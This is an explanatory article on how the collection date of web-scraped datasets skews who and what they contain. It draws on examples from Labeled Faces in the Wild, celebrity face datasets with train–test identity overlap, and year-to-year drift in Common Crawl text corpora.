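# How Web-Scraped Training Data Preserves the News of the Period When It Was Collected

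## How does the date of collection decide who is in a dataset?

Web-scraped datasets are collections of text or images that programs copy in bulk from public websites, with little human choice over individual items. Developers use them to train machine-learning models, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the program's outputs fit the examples in the dataset. Face-recognition models train on photographs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train mostly on text from the web.

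A person appears in a web-scraped dataset because somebody published something about them, the page was still online when a crawler copied it, and no later step removed it. A dataset collected in 2003 therefore contains a lot about the people in the news that year and almost nothing about a future president who was then a state legislator.

Prominence skew is the over-representation of people and topics that received heavy coverage, relative to a stated target population. Temporal skew occurs when more of a dataset comes from some periods than from others. The two usually occur together because each period has its own celebrities, but one can occur without the other. For example, a dataset with equal amounts of text from every year since 1990 could still consist mostly of pages about heads of government.

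Bias from the collection date differs from demographic bias and factual error. A dataset can hold equal numbers of men and women but include only people who were famous in 2003. It can also hold ten thousand accurate articles about one senator and none about the successor. A model that repeats those articles as current news will be wrong.

### From publication to training

Some people appear in news photographs far more often than others. In *Names and Faces*, Berg, Berg and colleagues collected about half a million captioned news photographs from Yahoo News over roughly two years. The face-recognition benchmark Labeled Faces in the Wild was later developed from this collection. A few people, including President George W. Bush, had hundreds to thousands of images, but most had one or a handful. The paper's example of someone with few images is a doctor holding up a fork that a patient had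 swallowed.

A page then has to stay online until a crawler finds it. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it reaches. Most open text corpora start from the crawls of Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008. It now publishes a new copy of part of the web, called a dump, about once a month. A dump typically contains more than two billion pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), a study based on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, reports that more than 80% of the training text of GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from this source.

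Since 2017 the crawler has chosen pages based on harmonic centrality, a score for how close a web domain is to all others through links. Direct links from other domains raise the score more than chains of links do. Domains with high scores are more likely to be in a crawl and have more of their pages copied. The crawler also gives higher priority to addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while. In August 2023 its database held 25 billion addresses and a monthly crawl covered about three billion, so a given month could include roughly one known address in eight. Someone covered by a national newspaper that many sites link to is more likely to appear in a crawl than someone covered by a parish newsletter, even with the same number of articles.

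The rules of the crawl also change over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) attributes a sharp change in three training corpora partly to Common Crawl widening its coverage in 2017. Site owners can also block the crawler. By the time of Baack's study, the New York Times and a growing number of other publishers were doing so through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers are asked not to visit.

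Developers then filter the pages, usually by keeping one language, dropping pages with words from a blocklist, and applying crude rules such as keeping only lines that end in punctuation. Many also use a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to keep pages that resemble a reference set of "good" text. For the web portion of the Pile, an open training corpus, that reference set was pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times by April 2020. A page about someone unknown to Reddit can still pass if it resembles those pages, but the pages it is compared with date from a particular period. Photographs are filtered too. Berg and colleagues' software could find only faces seen from the front, and they rejected small or badly aligned ones, which cut half a million pictures to 30,281 faces.

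Developers then remove duplicates, which are common in news; Berg and colleagues often found several copies of the same picture. Removing them should somewhat reduce the weight of heavily syndicated stories, but it helps less with near-duplicates, copies that differ slightly, such as an older version of an encyclopedia article. *TiC-LM* (2025), a test collection of 114 Common Crawl dumps from May 2013 to July 2024, does not by default remove pages from newer months that match older ones. Doing so might delete an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed, as may happen when the page's subject has just taken office.

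The remaining text goes into training, which has two phases. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on sample requests paired with good answers. Those examples have their own dates, so one model can contain traces of two collections made years apart. Developers also choose how often to repeat a source. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, which triples the weight of that month's descriptions of people.

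Researchers often measure the result with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms over all *n* tokens, and undo the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p* )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means that the model fits the text better. If a model has lower perplexity on the 2019 version of an article than on the 2023 version, it probably trained on more text like the 2019 version.

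The F1 score is the usual measure for tasks such as picking out people's names in a text. It combines precision, the share of the model's picks that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items it found: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a text contains sixteen names and a model marks ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Researchers normally compute such scores on a test set, examples they kept out of training.

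### A simple count

The path from publication to dataset reduces to a sum. Let *N*(*T*) be the number of pages about a person in a crawl at month *T*. Then

*N*(*T*) = Σ *P*(*m*) × *S*(*m*, *T*) × *F*(*m*), over all months *m* up to *T*

where *P*(*m*) is the number of pages that came out in month *m*, *S*(*m*, *T*) is the share of them still online at *T* that the crawler copies, and *F*(*m*) is the share that passes the filters, including the removal of duplicates.

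In an invented example, person A is the subject of 1,000 new web pages a month for the 12 months before a crawl and none earlier, while person B is the subject of 100 a month for the 20 years before it. Half of the surviving pages disappear every two years, the crawler finds every page that remains, and the filters keep them all. The crawl then contains about 10,290 of A's 12,000 pages and about 3,510 of B's 24,000. If A's coverage stops after that crawl and B's continues at the same rate, a crawl ten years later contains about 320 pages on A and still about 3,510 on B, because B's new pages replace the ones that disappear.

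The first crawl over-represents A, who accounts for 75% of the surviving pages but only 33% of everything published about the two people by then. The second crawl under-represents A, who accounts for 8% of the surviving pages but 25% of the coverage. The two crawls follow the same process and differ only in date.

The halving time does a lot of work here, as other invented values show:

| Time for half the pages to vanish | A at the first crawl | B at the first crawl | A ten years later | B ten years later |
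|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,910 | 1,780 | 9 | 1,780 |
| 2 years | 10,290 | 3,510 | 320 | 3,510 |
| 9 years | 11,590 | 12,280 | 5,360 | 14,080 |
| Pages never vanish | 12,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 |

A leads at the first crawl only if half the pages vanish within about eight years. Studies disagree on whether they do, and it is not obvious which study fits news about people. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. It estimated a half-life of about two years overall, nine years for home pages and one year for the pages beneath them, such as news articles. But the estimate excludes the roughly 35% of the sample that was still live in 2023, so it overstates how quickly pages disappear.

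*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, found much slower decay. In October 2023, it tested just under a million addresses from Common Crawl dumps. It found that 8% of the pages from the 2023 dump were gone, compared with 38% of those from 2013. If we use Pew's yearly figures instead of the invented halving, A keeps about 11,000 pages, and B keeps about 9,700 from the latest eleven years alone. B would then keep more pages than A unless fewer than about one in eight of B's older pages survived. However, Pew's figures probably understate the losses for fresh news, because the study counted only unambiguous error codes and because a page in the 2013 dump might already have been years old, past the age at which most pages disappear.

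Other samples give different rates of dead links. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) compares several, including 66.5% over nine years, from the marketing-software company Ahrefs, and 40% for outside links in New York Times pages from 2013. A's lead in the first crawl therefore depends on the numbers chosen. A's later decline relative to B is more reliable, because A loses ground to B in every row of the table.

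That decline happens only if the developer uses a single fresh crawl. Developers often pool many dumps, and a page that has vanished from the web stays in the old dump. If a developer combines the two crawls in the example (with the two-year halving) and removes exact repeats, A is back at 10,290 pages and B has about 6,910. A has more pages even though it was famous for only one year, B was covered steadily for thirty, and no one has written about A for a decade.

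### Writing date and crawl date

A broad crawl made just after an event holds little of what people will eventually write about it, because coverage rarely stops after the first reports. Trials, anniversaries, biographies and encyclopedia entries keep adding to it. If A in the example got 50 pages a month over the following decade instead of none, the second crawl alone would hold about 2,020 pages on A, and about 84% of them would date from after the year of fame.

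Scraped text can mention older years more often than recent ones. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Although the data run to December 2023, the most frequent year was 2008 in the first, general stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, more selective stage. These counts cannot separate text written in a given year from text written later about that year, but both peaks are about 13 to 15 years before the end of the data.

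The writing date is when someone wrote a text or took a photograph, and the crawl date is when a program copied it from the web. In a broad crawl they can be many years apart. Common Crawl aims to include a varied sample of the web in each dump and to copy popular pages again often, and much of each dump consists of pages it has crawled before. Its crawl engineer told Baack in 2023 that about half the addresses in a month's crawl had been in an earlier one. The share looks higher now. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.16 billion pages and 668 million new addresses, or 31%, and its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages and 479 million new addresses, or 23%. An address counts as new if Common Crawl had not crawled it before, so a new address may hold a page from 2009, and a previously crawled home page may carry that day's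 headlines.

In a news feed, the dates of publication and collection nearly coincide. Common Crawl keeps *News Crawl* separate because the main crawl's monthly schedule is poorly suited to developing stories. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable version of 1.3 billion articles from that feed, shows that the crawler copied most of them in the month of publication. Berg and colleagues' Yahoo News photographs are the same kind of collection. Because the material is copied so soon, almost none of it has had time to disappear, and these collections can contain hardly any retrospective writing or photography from later years.

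A news feed tends to over-represent what was current when it was collected, while a broad crawl contains mostly older material. The crawl can therefore under-represent the latest months, even when its name includes the latest date.

Neither kind has a fixed set of sources. *Infini-News* warns that from late 2023 the mix of sources may shift away from outlets that block the crawler. Publishers are also asking Common Crawl to remove their content from its existing archive, as in the letter described in the News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*. If it does, the record of past years will change as well.

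### Skewed relative to what?

Whether these counts are skewed depends on the target they are compared with. If the target is the general population, A and B are both heavily over-represented, since most people have no news coverage. If it is the questions that users will ask, A's 75% share might fit quite well in the month of the crawl but badly ten years later. Lasting importance is a harder target, because nobody can judge it with much confidence at the time. Person A may prove unimportant, or the year of heavy coverage may have been the start of something that historians will still be writing about, in pages written too late for the crawl to include.

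## What do face datasets built from news photographs show?

Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, is a set of 13,233 face photographs that computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst released in 2007 for testing face-recognition software. The photographs come from Berg and colleagues' Yahoo News collection, so they show the people news photographers were covering in about 2002 and 2003. Every face is labeled with a name, which makes it easy to count how often each person appears.

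### From captions to names

Berg and colleagues wanted a large set of named faces without labeling each one by hand. Their software first found 44,773 large, clear faces in the half-million pictures. It then tried to rotate and scale each face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sat in standard positions. This failed for about 10,000 faces, and about 4,000 more had captions with no name, which left 30,281 faces in the set.

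The software turned each of these faces into a list of numbers, designed so that pictures of the same person would have similar lists. For each picture, it tried every way of pairing the faces with the names in the caption, including leaving a face unnamed, and kept the one that fit best. It then recalculated the typical face for each name and repeated the pairing. This task is easier than general face recognition because a caption usually has no more than five names to choose from. The wording of the caption also helps. If a caption describes the tennis player Jennifer Capriati returning a ball to Julia Vakulenko, the picture probably shows Capriati, because her name comes first and is followed by a present-tense verb.

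Cleaning up such labels automatically tends to remove obscure people. *Names and Faces in the News*, an earlier paper by Berg, Berg and colleagues on the same collection, discarded every name with fewer than three pictures because its method needed several pictures to compare. This cut 27,742 faces to 19,355, and 26% of those still had the wrong name. A stricter filter lowered the error rate to 5.2% but kept only 4,545 faces.

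*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the technical report that Huang, Ramesh and colleagues released with the dataset, describes how the LFW team cleaned the data by hand instead. They went back to the raw pictures, ran a different face detector, deleted false detections and repeated photographs, and used the captions to name each face. They left out anyone they could not name from the caption or from general knowledge, but a person with only one usable picture could stay in. Most people in LFW, 4,069 of the 5,749, have a single photograph. The average is 2.3 photographs per person, and George W. Bush has 530, or 4.0% of the whole set.

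Like the photographs, the October 2007 report reflects the period when it was written. It explains that one of the name labels refers to "the current U.S. president", meaning George W. Bush, who left office in January 2009.

The dates of the pictures are harder to find in the documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions. One question is over what period the data was collected, and whether the items date from the same period. The answer in a prototype datasheet for LFW is "Unknown". The captions would have given a rough answer. The dated examples in Berg and colleagues' paper run from July 2002 to July 2003, apart from one from February 2004. Even pictures collected from a news feed can be older than the collection period, because news sites reuse old pictures. One caption reported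 that the model Claudia Schiffer had given birth in January 2003, but the photograph showed her on a television show a year earlier.

### Seven politicians

Many programmers first encounter LFW in *Faces recognition example using eigenfaces and SVMs*, a tutorial for scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for Python. The tutorial keeps only the people with at least 70 photographs, so that the model has enough examples of each. Seven people remain: Bush, Colin Powell, Donald Rumsfeld, Tony Blair, Gerhard Schröder, Ariel Sharon and Hugo Chávez. All of them held high office when Iraq was invaded in 2003. They make up 0.1% of the people in LFW and appear in 1,288 of its pictures, or 9.7%.

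Bush accounts for 41% of those 1,288 pictures. The tutorial sets aside a random quarter of them for testing, and 146 of these 322 test pictures are of Bush. A program that always answered "Bush" would therefore score 45%.

The tutorial's model does much better than that. It reduces each picture to 150 numbers and uses a standard classifier to choose among the seven names. In an older version of the page, it gets 264 of the 322 right, or 82%. That page has two sets of results, apparently from different runs:

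| Person | Test photographs | Recall | F1 | F1 in the other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 146 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Colin Powell | 60 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Tony Blair | 36 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Donald Rumsfeld | 27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gerhard Schröder | 25 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Hugo Chávez | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Ariel Sharon | 13 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

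The model recognizes Bush best in both sets of results. The order of the others is mostly noise. Sharon is last in one set and second in the other, and with 13 test pictures, a single mistake changes recall by nearly eight percentage points. Accuracy also does not consistently rise with the number of photographs. In the first run, Blair has a higher F1 score than Powell with far fewer pictures.

The model's 82% overall accuracy breaks down into 88% on pictures of Bush and 77% on pictures of everyone else. When it misnames one of the others, its most common wrong answer is "Bush" (13 of 40 errors). The tutorial's code already gives more weight to mistakes on people with fewer pictures, and without that correction the model might well make this mistake more often.

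The always-"Bush" program does poorly when the F1 scores are averaged with equal weight for each person, scoring 0.09 against the model's 0.75. But no average can correct for the people who are missing. The model can output only seven names, so it would give any later president or prime minister the name of somebody from 2003.

### Whom the news left out

Gebru and colleagues' datasheet also reports a 2014 audit by Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University, who estimated that LFW was 77.5% male and that it was 83.5% White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. Only 1.57% were aged 20 or under, and about two-thirds were over 40.

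The male majority does not depend on the few men with hundreds of photographs. The datasheet is unclear about whether its percentages refer to people or to pictures. If they refer to people, Bush counts only once. If they refer to pictures, removing all 530 of Bush would lower the male share only from 77.5% to about 76.6%, and removing those of all seven politicians would lower it to about 75%.

News selection probably explains much of this imbalance. The people in international news in 2003 were largely heads of government, ministers, generals and athletes, and most of them were men. The example captions are in English and credit Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, which may help explain why so few of the faces are Asian when more than half of the world's people live in Asia. News reports rarely name children, so LFW's rule against unnamed faces would have removed many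 of the children in the photographs.

Han and Jain examined the finished dataset, not the half-million pictures it was drawn from, so their audit cannot separate the effects of news editors' choices, the face detector and the naming rule.

These proportions are also not specific to 2002 and 2003. A news feed from 2013 would have contained mostly different names but perhaps a fairly similar share of middle-aged men.

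### Is the long tail natural?

In the collection built by Berg and colleagues, the 23 most frequent people each had more than 200 pictures and together made up at least 15% of the 30,281 faces, while many others had only a picture or two. The researchers did not see this imbalance as a flaw, because names in ordinary text follow the same pattern and they expected real uses of face recognition to do so as well. Their example was an airport security camera, which might record guards and airline staff every day but most travelers only once. A test set with equal numbers of pictures for everyone would not show how well software works under those conditions.

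The dataset's creators had another reason for taking the pictures as they came. Earlier datasets came mostly from laboratories, where researchers decided how many poses and lighting conditions to include. Software that did well on those datasets often failed in practice. Using whatever mix appeared in the news avoided such arbitrary choices.

This is a good argument about the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't establish who should appear most often. An airport camera mostly records people who work at that airport, while the people a news agency photographs most often are presidents. Two collections could have exactly the same distribution, with one person in 4% of the pictures and 71% of the people appearing only once, and have no people in common.

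Software that identifies people by name is limited by who appears in its training photographs, since learning to recognize Donald Rumsfeld doesn't help it recognize a baggage handler. The effect is less clear for software that only determines whether two pictures show the same person, because it can apply what it learned from one set of faces to another. But it still learns how a face changes between pictures from the people who appear repeatedly, and in LFW those are disproportionately politicians, photographed by professionals and facing the camera.

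Huang and colleagues, who created Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), made a more modest claim than Berg and colleagues had. They put "natural" in quotation marks and accepted that no single distribution of faces could suit every application. The biases they listed in 2007 were technical: few pictures in very poor light, few side views, and few from above or below. The LFW home page now adds that the set has very few children, no babies, hardly anyone over 80 and relatively few women, and warns against using it to vet commercial products. Neither list mentions the date of the pictures.

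### How the benchmark chooses its pairs

LFW's official test mostly avoids the problem of Bush's 530 photographs. The task is verification, in which the software decides whether two pictures show the same person. Half of the 6,000 pairs are matched (two pictures of one person) and half are mismatched.

To make a matched pair, Huang and colleagues picked a person at random from the 1,680 who have at least two photographs, then picked two of that person's pictures. Bush was therefore as likely to be picked as somebody with only two photographs. For a mismatched pair, they picked two people at random and one picture of each.

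Bush would have appeared far more often in the test if its matched pairs had been drawn from all possible ones. His 530 photographs make 530 × 529 / 2 = 140,185 pairs, while two photographs of a person make one. Under the method that Huang and colleagues used, each eligible person supplies about 1.8 of the 3,000 matched pairs on average. Bush probably supplies slightly more, because people with two photographs can supply only one pair, but it should still be only a handful.

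The test also divides the people in the dataset into ten groups. Software trains on nine groups and is tested on the tenth, and this repeats until each group has been the test group. Nobody in the training groups appears in the test group, so learning Bush's face in particular doesn't raise the software's score.

Two people picked at random usually look nothing alike, so most mismatched pairs are too easy to tell apart. A variant called Fine-grained LFW replaces the random mismatched pairs with 3,000 pairs of people who resemble each other.

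The test pairs are sampled evenly, but the training pairs may not be. Under the "image-restricted" rules, researchers train only on pairs that LFW supplies, which are sampled the same way as the test pairs. Under the "unrestricted" rules, they may use the names to make as many training pairs as they like. All 140,185 Bush pairs are then available in nine of the ten rounds, and researchers must decide for themselves whether to limit how many they use.

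Under either set of rules, the 4,069 people with one photograph can appear only in mismatched pairs. Everything that software learns from LFW about how one person's face varies therefore comes from the 29% of people who had two or more usable pictures in the news.

### From news feeds to celebrity lists

LFW has few pictures of most people, and later methods needed many. Researchers began to start from a list of famous names and search the web for pictures of each. PubFig, a dataset of public figures from 2009, was an early example, and Oxford University's VGG Face followed in 2015. The table gives their approximate sizes and those of some successors:

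| Dataset | People | Pictures | Pictures per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 5,749 | 13,233 | 2.3 |
| PubFig | 200 | 58,797 | 290 |
| VGG Face | 2,622 | 2.6 million | 990 |
| VGGFace2 | 9,000 | 3.3 million | 370 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| WebFace42M | 2.06 million | 42.5 million | 21 |

Starting from a list of celebrities skews a dataset differently than starting from a news feed. A researcher can even out the number of pictures by stopping after a few hundred of each person. But the list leaves out the obscure people whom a news feed picks up by accident, such as the doctor with the fork in Berg and colleagues' collection. A web search can also return pictures from a person's whole career, so the photographs are spread over more years than those from a news feed. The dataset still reflects when the list was made, because anyone who became famous later is missing.

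Some face datasets also reuse name lists from older ones. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contamination at the Operating Point* that WebFace42M took part of its name list from MS-Celeb-1M, a 2016 dataset. Most of the people in the older set are also in the newer one.

### The same famous people in training and testing

If two teams collect pictures of famous people, their datasets will include many of the same people. This is a problem when one dataset is used for training and the other for testing.

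LFW's creators anticipated this, at least in part. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) wrote in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, an update to the original report, that software trained on outside data had become a major obstacle to fair comparison. In a later survey, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues state the resulting rule that researchers may train on other photographs labeled with names, as long as none of them show anyone in the test.

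According to the survey, human volunteers broke this rule without meaning to, because many of the faces belonged to celebrities they had seen before. The volunteers scored 99.2% on LFW, and researchers then treated that score as a target. When the face was cut out of the pictures, people still scored 94.27% using only the hair, body and background.

Software has often broken the rule too. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared LFW with MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that many researchers use for training. For each of the 12,000 pictures in LFW's test pairs, a program picked the two most similar pictures in MS1MV2, and human annotators judged all 24,000 resulting pairs. They found 2,009 people in both datasets, or 46.93% of the people in the test. In 384 cases, the two datasets had the same photograph or nearly the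 same one.

Wu and colleagues then trained six recognition methods with and without those people, keeping the size of the training set about equal. The summary row in the paper's table lists the benefit of overlap as 0.04 percentage points on LFW and up to 1.01 on harder tests that use the same people. But that row almost exactly repeats the results of one of the six methods. Averaging all six from the same table gives a benefit of less than 0.01 points on LFW, 0.6 on a version with face masks added, and 1.0 on a version with small distortions designed to fool the software.

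The benefit also depended on each person having a single label. MS1MV2 had given some people several labels, including three for Arnold Schwarzenegger. Before the researchers merged these duplicates, four of the six methods did slightly worse on average on LFW and its cross-age and cross-pose versions with the overlapping people than without them.

The effect on ordinary accuracy is small, and on LFW it is close to zero. It can be much larger under the conditions in which governments use face recognition. A border system compares so many strangers that it must make very few false matches. Its engineers therefore choose a threshold, the similarity score above which the system accepts two pictures as the same person, so that it wrongly accepts perhaps one pair of strangers in a million. They then count how many pairs of pictures of the same person it rejects.

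Dai and colleagues measured how a face recognition model's error rate changes when the people in its test set also appear in its training data. They trained the model on WebFace42M and tested it on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 93,431 people, an estimated 88.6% of whom were also in the training data. With everyone included, the model rejected 1.38% of genuine pairs at a setting of one false match in a million. After the researchers removed the overlapping people and a few hundred duplicates, it rejected 19.14%, about 14 times the original rate. At a looser setting of one false match in ten thousand, the rejection rate rose by a factor of 3.6. Removing a similar number of people at random made almost no difference.

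Training pushes apart the faces of different people in the training set, so the model rarely confuses them. When a test is full of these people, a lower threshold is enough to keep false matches down to one in a million, and it lets more genuine pairs through. This accounts for about half of the effect at the strictest setting. The rest arises because the model is worse at matching two pictures of someone who wasn't in the training set, whatever the threshold.

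The factor of 14 is not a reliable guide to published scores in general, because MS1MV3 is normally a training set and an overlap of nearly nine people in ten is extreme. The people who remained after the removal are missing from a list of two million names, so they may also differ in other ways, such as having poorer photographs or more wrong labels. Removing people at random does not rule that out.

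Real benchmarks overlap less. The same audit flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C, a commonly used benchmark, as present in WebFace42M, though a manual check suggested that the true figure was nearer 10%. The makers of WebFace42M had said that they removed the people in both IJB-C and LFW. For LFW, the audit found almost no overlap beyond what it would flag by mistake.

The clearest evidence that fame causes the overlap comes from five test sets of people wearing masks. Two drew their people from lists of Chinese celebrities, and the audit found 60.0% and 49.3% of those people in WebFace42M. For the other three, researchers photographed volunteers, and the audit found 0%, 0% and 0.3% of them.

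Overlap may also make software that names people seem more accurate than it is. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Dulhanty and Wong in which a model correctly identified 79.71% of people whose names were on its training list and 75.73% of those whose names were not.

### Still in use

Learned-Miller and colleagues counted more than 50 papers that had improved on the best LFW score, and described some results as approaching 100%. By the time of Wu and colleagues' study, all six methods scored at least 99.7%, and the differences between them were too small to show which was better.

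The dataset has remained in use as a benchmark anyway, partly because its creators avoid changing it. They know that some pictures are mislabeled, such as one labeled Recep Tayyip Erdoğan that shows another Turkish politician, Abdullah Gül. They leave these errors in so that new scores remain comparable with old ones, and they would have the same reason not to replace the people in it.

Researchers have also built new tests using the old list of names. One pairs pictures of the same people at different ages, and another uses different poses. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a third team added artificial masks to the faces in the age test, so a test for the conditions of 2020 used people who had been in the news in 2002 and 2003.

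Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cite LFW, MS-Celeb-1M or a third dataset, and found that researchers kept using derived versions of MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft withdrew the original. Dai and colleagues used one such version, MS1MV3, in November 2026.

Dai and colleagues audited LFW for overlap and, in the same paper, used it to check that they had loaded other people's models correctly. One model matched its published score of 99.82%, or about 11 errors in 6,000 test pairs. LFW's home page lists at least six test pairs that are mislabeled.

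## Which periods and whose stories fill the web text used to train language models?

Web pages often give no indication of when they were written, and a crawler records only the day it copied the page. Anyone who wants to know which years a text corpus covers therefore has to estimate.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues published one of the first estimates of the age of pages in a large corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They studied C4, a set of 365 million English documents that Google researchers had filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl dump. They drew a million addresses at random and looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved each one. By that measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable number were 10 to 20 years older than the crawl.

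The date of the first saved copy can make text look newer or older than it is. The Archive sometimes finds a page months after publication, while a newspaper's home page first saved in 1998 might carry that morning's headlines in April 2019. The Archive also had copies of only about 65% of C4's addresses. The share from 2011 to 2019 would fall to about 60% if every page without a date were from before 2011, and rise to about 95% if none were.

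This method will probably work less well for recent local news. According to a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *internet archive* page, Nieman Lab counted more than 340 US local news sites that limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories.

### Thirteen years of crawls

C4 comes from a single month's crawl, but many newer corpora pool crawls from many years, so researchers can compare crawls from different years. Thomas and colleagues did this for three open corpora that different teams had filtered from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). A trend that appears in all three is less likely to come from one team's filter.

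The median document grew longer over the years in every corpus, and the text became easier to compress. Compression programs replace repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more. The increase in length may partly explain the easier compression, because a longer document gives the program more earlier text to refer back to.

The mix of topics, which the researchers measured with an automatic classifier, moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year. So did the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. To compare meaning more broadly, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to documents so that similar documents get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each crawl year and measured how far each average lay from that of 2013:

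drift(*y*) = ‖ average embedding in year *y* − average embedding in 2013 ‖

This distance also grew almost every year with each of the three embedding models they used. It is hard to interpret on its own, so they compared it with the distances between corpora. The drift within one corpus reached roughly the distance between the 2013 portions of DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, and half the distance between the 2013 portions of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. By this measure, choosing different crawl years can change a training set about as much as using a different team's filter. The spread of documents within each year changed much less than the average did.

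Language models probably caused some of the recent change. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector that estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, the estimate was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The frequency of four phrases common in chatbot output, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", followed the same pattern. Detectors make mistakes, and the last of these phrases also appears in articles that people write about chatbots. But both measures started rising at the same time, so the increase is probably real. Machine-written text can't explain the other trends, which began years earlier.

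The filters might also have caused some of the drift. Thomas and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the average quality scores of the documents in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline barely changed from year to year. This is fairly weak evidence, since a filter that keeps only pages above a fixed score will tend to produce a steady average even if very different kinds of pages pass it.

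All of these comparisons date pages by when they were crawled, not when they were written, and the same page can appear under several crawl years. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state-owned or state-influenced news outlets from FineWeb (the larger corpus behind FineWeb-Edu) and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave only 58 million. Repeated pages make neighboring crawl years look more alike, so newly written text may have changed faster than these measurements suggest.

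### When the crawler changes

The sharpest yearly change in all three corpora came in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts (web servers with their own names) doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. This happened because Common Crawl had started crawling more sites, not because the web had grown that much.

Common Crawl's *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) reports that the crawler added pages within two links of the million most popular domains, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa. It also used sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers, and the domain names of several European countries, including Germany, France, Poland and Russia.

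In April, Common Crawl ranked hosts by harmonic centrality and added 390 million addresses within two links of the home pages of the 16 million top-ranked hosts. Later that year, it extended the search to four links from the top 50 million. The following January, it added 1.1 billion new addresses and reduced the overlap between successive crawls, so two months' crawls together covered 6 billion addresses.

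If a small Polish newspaper has been online since 2005 but first enters the crawl in 2017, a researcher who counts mentions of the local mayor by crawl year would see the mayor seem to become famous in 2017, perhaps after leaving office. Comparing only the hosts that appear in every year would avoid this error, but it would also exclude the newspaper.

A similar problem may affect one of Li and colleagues' findings. They divided state media into outlets whose governments control the content and editorially independent ones such as the BBC. In late 2016, the controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from about 40% to about 60%, because their pages more than doubled while the others held steady. The researchers attribute the rise to an increase in controlled content. However, the January 2017 announcement describes the sitemaps and the European domains as steps that Common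 Crawl was continuing, so the crawler may already have been changing when the share rose.

### How much of the text is news?

News is much more common among the largest sites than on the web as a whole. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the sites behind three corpora: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. News sites and periodicals made up half of the 2,000 largest domains by amount of text, but only 5% of a random sample. Most sites in the random sample were organizational or personal websites.

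The researchers combined the two samples to estimate how much of each corpus is news:

| Corpus | Crawl dates | News share of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | 11.5% | 7.6–15.4% |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 16.8% | 6.0–27.6% |
| Dolma | May 2020 to June 2023 | 22.9% | 12.0–33.8% |

Longpre and colleagues see the differences among the corpora as a sign that curation matters. That is plausible, but the intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. The estimate for C4 is consistent with a Washington Post analysis reported in the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. That analysis put "News and Media", a category broad enough to include Wikipedia, at 13% of C4.

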